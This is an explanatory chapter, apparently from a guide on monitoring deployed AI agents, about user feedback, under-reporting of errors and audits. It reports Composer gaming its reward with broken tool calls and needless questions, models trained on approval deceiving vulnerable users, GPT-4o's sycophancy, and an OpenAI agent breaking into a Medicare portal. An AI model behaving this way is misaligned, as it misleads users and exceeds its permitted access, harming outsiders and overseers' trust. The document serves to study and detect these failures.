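Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe a system that repairs small models with narrow jobs, such as sorting customers' messages by what they want. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the work an engineer would otherwise do. It starts from logs in which a person or an automated judge has marked each result as a pass or a failure and supplied a corrected output. It then diagnoses the failures in four stages:

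1. **Read the logs.** Separate the failures from the passes.
2. **Classify the failures.** Group similar ones, and mark each group as fixable by training or as the result of something else, such as a badly designed prompt.
3. **Confirm each weakness.** Write new inputs that should trigger the failure and try them on the deployed model. If the model confuses two categories, for example, write cases on the border between them.
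4. **Check the model's history.** Find out what training data the model has already received, so that the new data fills gaps instead of repeating old examples.

The second stage could keep the shop from training a model when it only needs to fix a tool, such as the refund tool with unclear output.

For failures that training can fix, Pioneer Agent builds a dataset from corrected failures, earlier training data and "hard negatives", which are similar inputs that need a different answer. If the shop trained only on refunds waiting for approval, the model might start telling every customer that their refund was waiting. Adding cases in which the tool returned "paid" would teach the model to distinguish paid refunds from waiting ones.

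Pioneer Agent retrains from the original base model each time, so going back to an earlier dataset removes the effects of a bad one. By default, it accepts a new version only if it scores at least 96% on the past failures and breaks no more than two cases that used to pass. It can lower the 96% target if it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures.

Atreja and colleagues tested Pioneer Agent on synthetic logs from seven tasks, adding three batches in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of examples would teach the wrong behavior. These "poison" examples included questions with false premises, swapped labels and attempts to hijack the model. They compared Pioneer Agent with simple retraining, which used all the data, including many wrong or missing corrections, and released every new version. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks, with the tested model in brackets.

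| Task | Pioneer Agent, clean data | Simple retraining, clean data | Pioneer Agent, best version | Simple retraining, after the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (Qwen3-8B) | 75.9% | 71.6% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Math (Llama 3.2-3B) | 27.8% | 19.8% | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| Science questions (Llama 3.2-3B) | 74.2% | 52.9% | 78.4% | 55.8% |
| Trivia (Llama 3.2-3B) | 73.5% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 33.1% |
| Writing code (Qwen3-8B) | 89.0% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 72.5% |

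The paper's abstract states that simple retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between simple retraining and Pioneer Agent on trivia. The gap was already 39.5 points before any poisoned data was added, and simple retraining lost only 0.9 points afterwards. Its largest loss between the clean data and the last batch was 6.9 points, on math with Qwen3-8B, and it improved on science questions. Much of Pioneer Agent's advantage therefore came from better training on clean data. Pioneer Agent's scores also couldn't fall from batch to batch, because it returned to the previous version whenever a new one scored lower.

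A more controlled test gave every method correct labels, even for the poisoned examples. On 572 math questions, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, training only on clean data scored 71.2%, and training on everything scored 64.4%. Removing bad examples clearly helped, but Pioneer Agent's one-point lead over training only on clean data is about six questions and could easily be chance.

The added poisoned data was also easier to plan for than a deliberate campaign, in which people submit false ratings to teach an agent bad behavior. A company that trains on ratings should therefore limit how much any person or group can influence the result.

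### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions users accept or reject. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of this work, each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

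The reward trains the model to make a suggestion only when the user is likely enough to accept it. For example, a developer could give 3 points for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 3*p* − (1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%, so the best strategy is to stay silent below that point.

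Developers still have to define what counts as a rejection. In an open-source example, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. This is simple to measure, but it counts a programmer who stops to think as someone who disliked the suggestion.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version of Tab released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and users typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions. With an earlier acceptance rate of 25%, for instance, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for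 every 100 suggestions the old model made. That would matter to a programmer who keeps losing concentration, but acceptance rates don't show whether the accepted code was correct.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, and produces a new version about every five hours. Cursor argues that training with real users avoids the inaccuracies of simulated ones.

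The reported gains for Composer 1.5 are small. According to daily.dev, its edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* attributes these figures to A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Comparing the two groups makes it more likely that the training caused the changes.

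Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. It made broken tool calls when it was likely to fail, and it asked unnecessary questions instead of editing code, since users couldn't reject edits it hadn't made.

The scoring that worked for Tab may help explain this. If kept edits earn 1 point, undone edits lose 1 point and asking a question scores 0, the agent does better by asking whenever it has less than a 50% chance of success. Silence is often the right choice for an autocomplete tool, because the programmer can keep typing. But an agent asked to fix a bug shouldn't avoid a penalty by leaving it alone. If the shop trained its agent on ratings, it should also check whether the agent had started handing difficult customers to human staff, since ratings after the handoff wouldn't count against the agent.

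### When users prefer the wrong answer

Broken tool calls are visible in a log, but a false answer is harder to spot when users sincerely approve of it.

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's customers ask about refunds that are still waiting for approval. The table shows invented results for two replies the agent could give.

| | "We have paid your refund" (false) | "Your refund is waiting for approval" (true) |
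|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 200 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 90 |
| Net rating | +190 | −30 |
| Customers who contact the shop again within two weeks | 400 | 100 |
| Net rating minus repeat contacts | −210 | −130 |

If the shop rewarded the agent for ratings alone, training would teach it to tell customers that it had paid them, whether or not it had. This could happen even if every rating were honest, because customers rate the answer before they know whether it is true. If the shop also subtracted points for repeat contacts, training would discourage the false claim. But the shop would have to wait two weeks to count those contacts, and some customers will never discover that they were misled.

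In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to deceive or manipulate those users. In one setting, an assistant whose booking attempts had failed learned to tell users that the bookings had succeeded.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and deceive them while behaving well with everyone else. If the shop's agent deceived 2% of its customers, a reviewer who read 50 random sessions would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. Filtering the training data with an LLM judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

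These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they don't show how often it does so in practice, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which manipulation would be rewarded. The clearest case involving real users came the following year, and it was less extreme but reached far more people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

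OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

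The refund example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. Ratings give the false reply an average of 0.19 points per customer and the true reply −0.03. Suppose the shop's main reward comes from an LLM judge that is poor at spotting false claims of success, and gives the true reply an average of 0.6 and the false one 0.5.

| Weight on judge / ratings | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
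| 80% / 20% | 0.474 | 0.438 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.348 | 0.376 |

The false reply gets the higher score once the judge's share of the weight falls below about 69%, even though neither the judge nor the customers have changed. If the judge were more accurate, ratings could have more weight before this happened.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline test results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. In hands-on testing, expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style, though some said its behavior felt slightly off.

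OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and the testers' impressions. It chose the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. An update trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are worse. The testers' doubts were vague, but they depended less on the signals used in training.

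The release and its reversal took less than a week:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday, April 25 | The release reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes its instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
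| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

Changing the instructions first was sensible because it reduced the harm while engineers restored the old model without disrupting the service. The update did more harm than necessary in the two days before that. OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and expanded it from a small test to everyone in about a day, which left little time for a larger group of users to notice the problem first.

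In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually regret advice they liked at first, as with the shop's repeat contacts. But it won't help much when they never find out the advice was bad, or when they remain happy with a model that always agrees with them.

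In its later account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and false answers as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

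The most important of these changes is probably letting testers block a release based on a judgment they can't yet quantify, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It will also delay some good updates, since testers can dislike a model just because it is unfamiliar. The shop could limit these delays by asking testers to point to specific conversations and checking them against its policies and payment records. If the agent had told customers that queued refunds were complete, the shop would find the error in the payment records, no matter how many of those customers had clicked thumbs-up.

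## Errors that users do not report

Many users who receive a wrong answer leave no rating, complaint or correction, so the online shop needs to know why customers stay silent before it can interpret a month with few complaints.

### Five reasons for silence

Some users can't see the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of an instruction to install a program only if the user is an administrator. Changing "True" to "False" reverses the condition, so only non-administrators can install it, but the line still reads naturally. Someone who asked a coding agent for that line would have to test it or read it very carefully to catch the mistake.

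Other users notice the error but don't report it. Suppose the shop's agent gives a customer the wrong opening hours. She sees the correct hours on the website, visits then, and has no reason to go back to the chat.

A user may also gain from the error and so have a reason not to report it, as when an agent refunds a customer $400 for a $40 lamp.

Some users discover an error only after they have left the chat. If an agent books a lamp delivery for the wrong week, the customer finds out when the lamp doesn't arrive. By then the chat and its thumbs-down button have closed, so she calls the courier or buys a lamp elsewhere instead of reporting the error.

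Finally, the person harmed may never have used the agent. If the agent gives one customer another customer's address, the person whose address it disclosed may never find out, because they weren't in the conversation.

A more prominent feedback button would help mainly when a customer notices an error, such as wrong opening hours, but not when the agent gives away someone's address.

### What the number of reports can show

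Suppose the shop's customers notice half of the agent's 4,000 monthly errors and report 5% of the ones they notice, which gives 100 true reports. Suppose they also complain in 0.1% of the 96,000 sessions without errors, for instance because they dislike the returns policy. These complaints add 96 mistaken reports.

The reports then have a precision of 51% (100 of 196) and a recall of 2.5% (100 of 4,000). The table shows what happens if the number of errors doubles.

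| | Now | Errors double, same mix | Errors double, all new ones invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with errors | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors that customers notice | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| True reports | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Mistaken reports | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| All reports | 196 | 292 | 192 |

If errors double and the mix of errors stays the same, reports rise by only 49%, because reports of errors that didn't happen don't increase. An alarm set to go off at a 50% rise would miss the doubling. If customers can't see any of the new errors, reports fall slightly, because there are fewer error-free sessions for customers to report by mistake.

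Smaller changes would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A count that averages 196 will often vary by chance between about 170 and 225, while a 10% rise in errors would add only about 10 reports.

Reports can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. If a better button doubled the share of customers who report, both true and mistaken reports would double, and the agent would seem to have become much worse. The button would still be useful because engineers would have twice as many true reports to investigate. But recall, the share of errors that get reported, would rise only to 5%. Even if every customer who noticed an error reported it, recall would be 50%.

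### How realistic the rates are

The invented 5% response rate is hard to replace with a measured one. NVIDIA's internal assistant received about one thumbs-down for every 60 employees over three months, but calculating a response rate would also require knowing how many bad answers the employees noticed.

There is more evidence that people miss errors, though none of it comes from ordinary customers. Wu estimates that a reader caught about 70% of silent failures, but this estimate can't include failures that nobody found. One of the two people who read a food-ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues caught only 8 or 9 of the 15 conversations with defects. Both readers were looking for defects, whereas customers are trying to order food.

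People may also lack the knowledge to recognize an error even when someone points it out. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators check whether revised answers had fixed a known mistake, the annotators marked 16 of 110 answers as too unfamiliar to judge. A user who asks an agent for help because a subject is new to them is in a worse position, since nobody has told them where the mistake is.

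The shop's assumption that customers notice half of all errors is therefore a guess, and the true share depends on the type of error. Customers probably notice most wrong order numbers but few wrong statements about tax.

### A comparison with drug side effects

Researchers have measured under-reporting much more thoroughly in drug safety. Many countries ask doctors and other health professionals to report suspected side effects. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies that estimated the share of side effects that go unreported. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, their review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and included 43 estimates. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%.

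Serious reactions often went unreported too, with a median underreporting rate of 85% for specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Over six years, the national reporting program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases. But at one Australian center, staff reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The shop shouldn't assume that people will report the worst errors, and it can't use another company's reporting rate to estimate its own.

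Even professionals may not know where to send a report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a side effect. The shop can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by putting a report button in the chat and a link in the follow-up emails.

The median of 94% is close to the shop's 97.5%, but the shop's figure is invented. Health professionals have medical training, and reporting side effects is part of their work, while customers have no duty to report errors to the shop. The drug studies also counted side effects that monitoring could detect in a patient, whereas some false answers have no effect the customer could notice. These differences suggest that under-reporting could be worse for agents.

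An engineer at the shop can investigate a report by opening the trace and comparing the agent's answer with the tool's output, whereas a doctor often can't be sure that a drug caused a patient's rash. But a drug stays the same for years while reports accumulate, and the shop may rewrite its agent's instructions every week. By the time it has 100 reports, many may concern versions it no longer uses.

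The shop could measure under-reporting the way drug researchers do. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for them. The shop could compare confirmed reports per 10,000 sessions with errors per 10,000 sessions in a random audit. In the example, these figures would be 10 and 400, so there would be about 40 errors for each confirmed report.

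### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that this happened "during internal training and evaluation". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that it involved an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and that the model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

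OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, then read internal files and wrote a test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

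This table is based mainly on government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and uses Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, around 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
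| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of that inbox |
| September 15 | Its staff confirm the vulnerability |
| September 24 | Australia announces the breach |

(Some reports give June 18, because it was still June 18 in the United States.)

OpenAI discovered its agent's access to an Australian government health portal by searching its own records. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs for other cases. The run that accessed the portal was internal, so no customer could complain, and Services Australia hadn't noticed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

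User feedback might not have exposed the error even if a member of the public had asked the question. That person would have seen only an answer about spending on medicines, and might have been pleased with it. The evidence of harm was in the agent's actions on someone else's server.

The review took place 54 days after the access, and OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the people affected. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" during that time. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later accepted that waiting was the wrong choice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as telling a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

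OpenAI's first account was still incomplete despite the extra weeks. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But according to IT-Online, its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A company that finds harm to an outsider should therefore notify them early and correct the details as it learns more, because the outsider may have evidence that the company lacks.

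### Finding errors without waiting for reports

Random audits can find errors no matter why customers did not report them, because the shop chooses which sessions to read without regard to complaints. They work poorly for very rare errors, such as a break-in that happens in one run in a million.

To find such errors, a company has to search all its records for a specific pattern. In the Medicare case, the portal had refused some of the agent's requests for information. A fixed check could flag runs in which a website refuses a request and the agent later gets non-public files from the same site. Some of these runs would be legitimate, for example when the agent logs in with a password it has permission to use, so someone would have to read the flagged runs.

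A log search that finds nothing may have missed errors that don't fit its search pattern. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is reassuring about the behavior Anthropic looked for, but it doesn't rule out behavior its search couldn't recognize.

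Searches can also run while the agent is working. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorized access within 48 hours. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare access too. How carefully staff treat these alarms will depend partly on how often harmless activity sets them off, which hasn't been shown.

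The shop can check real outcomes as well as traces, without waiting for anyone to complain. Every night, a program could compare each refund the agent promised with the payment company's records. It would find the customer who doesn't know their refund is stuck in a queue. If it also compared the refund amount with the order, it would find the customer who received $400 for a $40 lamp.

Many errors leave no outcome to check. If a shop's agent gives a customer bad advice about wiring a lamp, the shop's databases will look the same as if the advice had been good. Outcome checks also miss an agent that reaches the right result by the wrong process, which Kathy Baxter of Salesforce calls "actually a liability". She recommends also looking at the agent's sources and reasoning.

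When the shop has no record of the outcome, it could pick a random sample of sessions and message each customer two weeks later to ask whether the problem was solved. This reaches people who left before the error appeared, but those who answer may not be typical. Suppose the shop asks 1,000 customers, 200 reply, and 30 of them say no. That is 15% of the replies, but the share of all 1,000 whose problem was not solved could be anywhere from 3% to 83%, because the shop knows nothing about the other 800. It could narrow this range by calling some of those who didn't reply.

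People who aren't customers need their own way to report harm. If a shop's complaint form requires an order number, someone who keeps receiving a stranger's order emails can't use it. The form should ask what happened and when. Non-customers won't know a session identifier, so staff should be able to search the logs by the email address, street address or website the agent used. An agent that visits other organizations' websites should also identify its operator and give a contact address in its requests.

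Outsiders can report harm only if they notice it and connect it to the agent, and Services Australia did neither. The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours for the daily inbox check, and the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent it. That email went from the developer to the victim, but a complaint from a victim to a developer could be delayed in the same way.

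Australia is considering rules to speed up disclosure. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. If the companies give them access to the logs, the experts could alert outsiders to harm that the outsiders haven't noticed.

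In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review asks officials only to consider reporting deadlines and sets no rule or start date, although Infobae describes incident reporting as becoming mandatory.

### Estimating what two methods both missed

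The shop can use two imperfect ways of finding errors to estimate how many errors neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose the shop confirms 100 errors from customers' reports. Its LLM judge separately flags 8,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm errors in 3,200 of them. Of the 100 reported errors, 80 are also among the judge's 3,200. The calculation has two steps:

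1. The judge found 80 of the 100 reported errors, so its recall on reported errors is 80%.
2. If its recall is the same for all errors, the 3,200 it found are 80% of the total. The total is therefore 3,200 / 0.80, or 4,000.

Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same result: 100 × 3,200 / 80 = 4,000. The table shows the remaining values.

| | Judge found | Judge missed | Total |
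|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not reported | 3,120 | 780 (estimated) | 3,900 |
| Total | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |

The two methods together found 3,220 errors and missed an estimated 780, which puts the total at about 4,000. Because the overlap between the methods comes from only 100 reports, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 3,600 to 4,400.

Instead of reading all 8,000 flagged sessions, the shop could read a random sample of 500. If it found 200 errors, it would estimate that the full set contained 3,200. It would also read the 196 customer reports to confirm which are true and check whether the judge had flagged those sessions. In total, it would read about 700 sessions, although sampling would make the estimate less precise.

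The method assumes that the judge is no more likely to find an error that customers report than any other error. This will often be false, because customers and the judge may both notice an obvious contradiction and both believe a confident false claim. Suppose there are still 4,000 errors and the judge still finds 3,200, but because both tend to catch the more visible errors, the judge finds 95 of the 100 that customers report. The estimate falls to 100 × 3,200 / 95, or about 3,370. The shop would conclude that customers and the judge had both missed about 160 errors, when they had both missed 795.

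The estimate can also be too high. Customers know whether money has arrived in their accounts, so they catch some errors that judges miss. If customers mostly reported such errors, the overlap might be only 50, and the estimate would be 6,400.

In a small real example, the two readers of the food-ordering agent's conversations together found 15 with defects. The method gives a total of 15 or 16, depending on which reader raised the one false alarm. This suggests that together they missed almost nothing, but they read the same text. Both would have missed a confirmed order that never reached the kitchen if the conversation didn't show the failure.

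The assumption is more plausible when the methods rely on different evidence. For refund errors, the shop could pair the judge with the nightly comparison of payment records. A random audit is better still, because choosing sessions by chance can't favor visible errors. If 500 random sessions contained 20 errors and the judge had found 16 of them, the estimate would again be 4,000. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few errors. If the judge had found 14 of the 20, it would be about 4,600, and with 18 it would be about 3,600.

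Even an audit misses errors that leave no sign in the trace or in any other record the reviewers check. For example, an audit that produced an estimate of 4,000 errors would have produced the same estimate if the agent had made another 500 errors of this kind.
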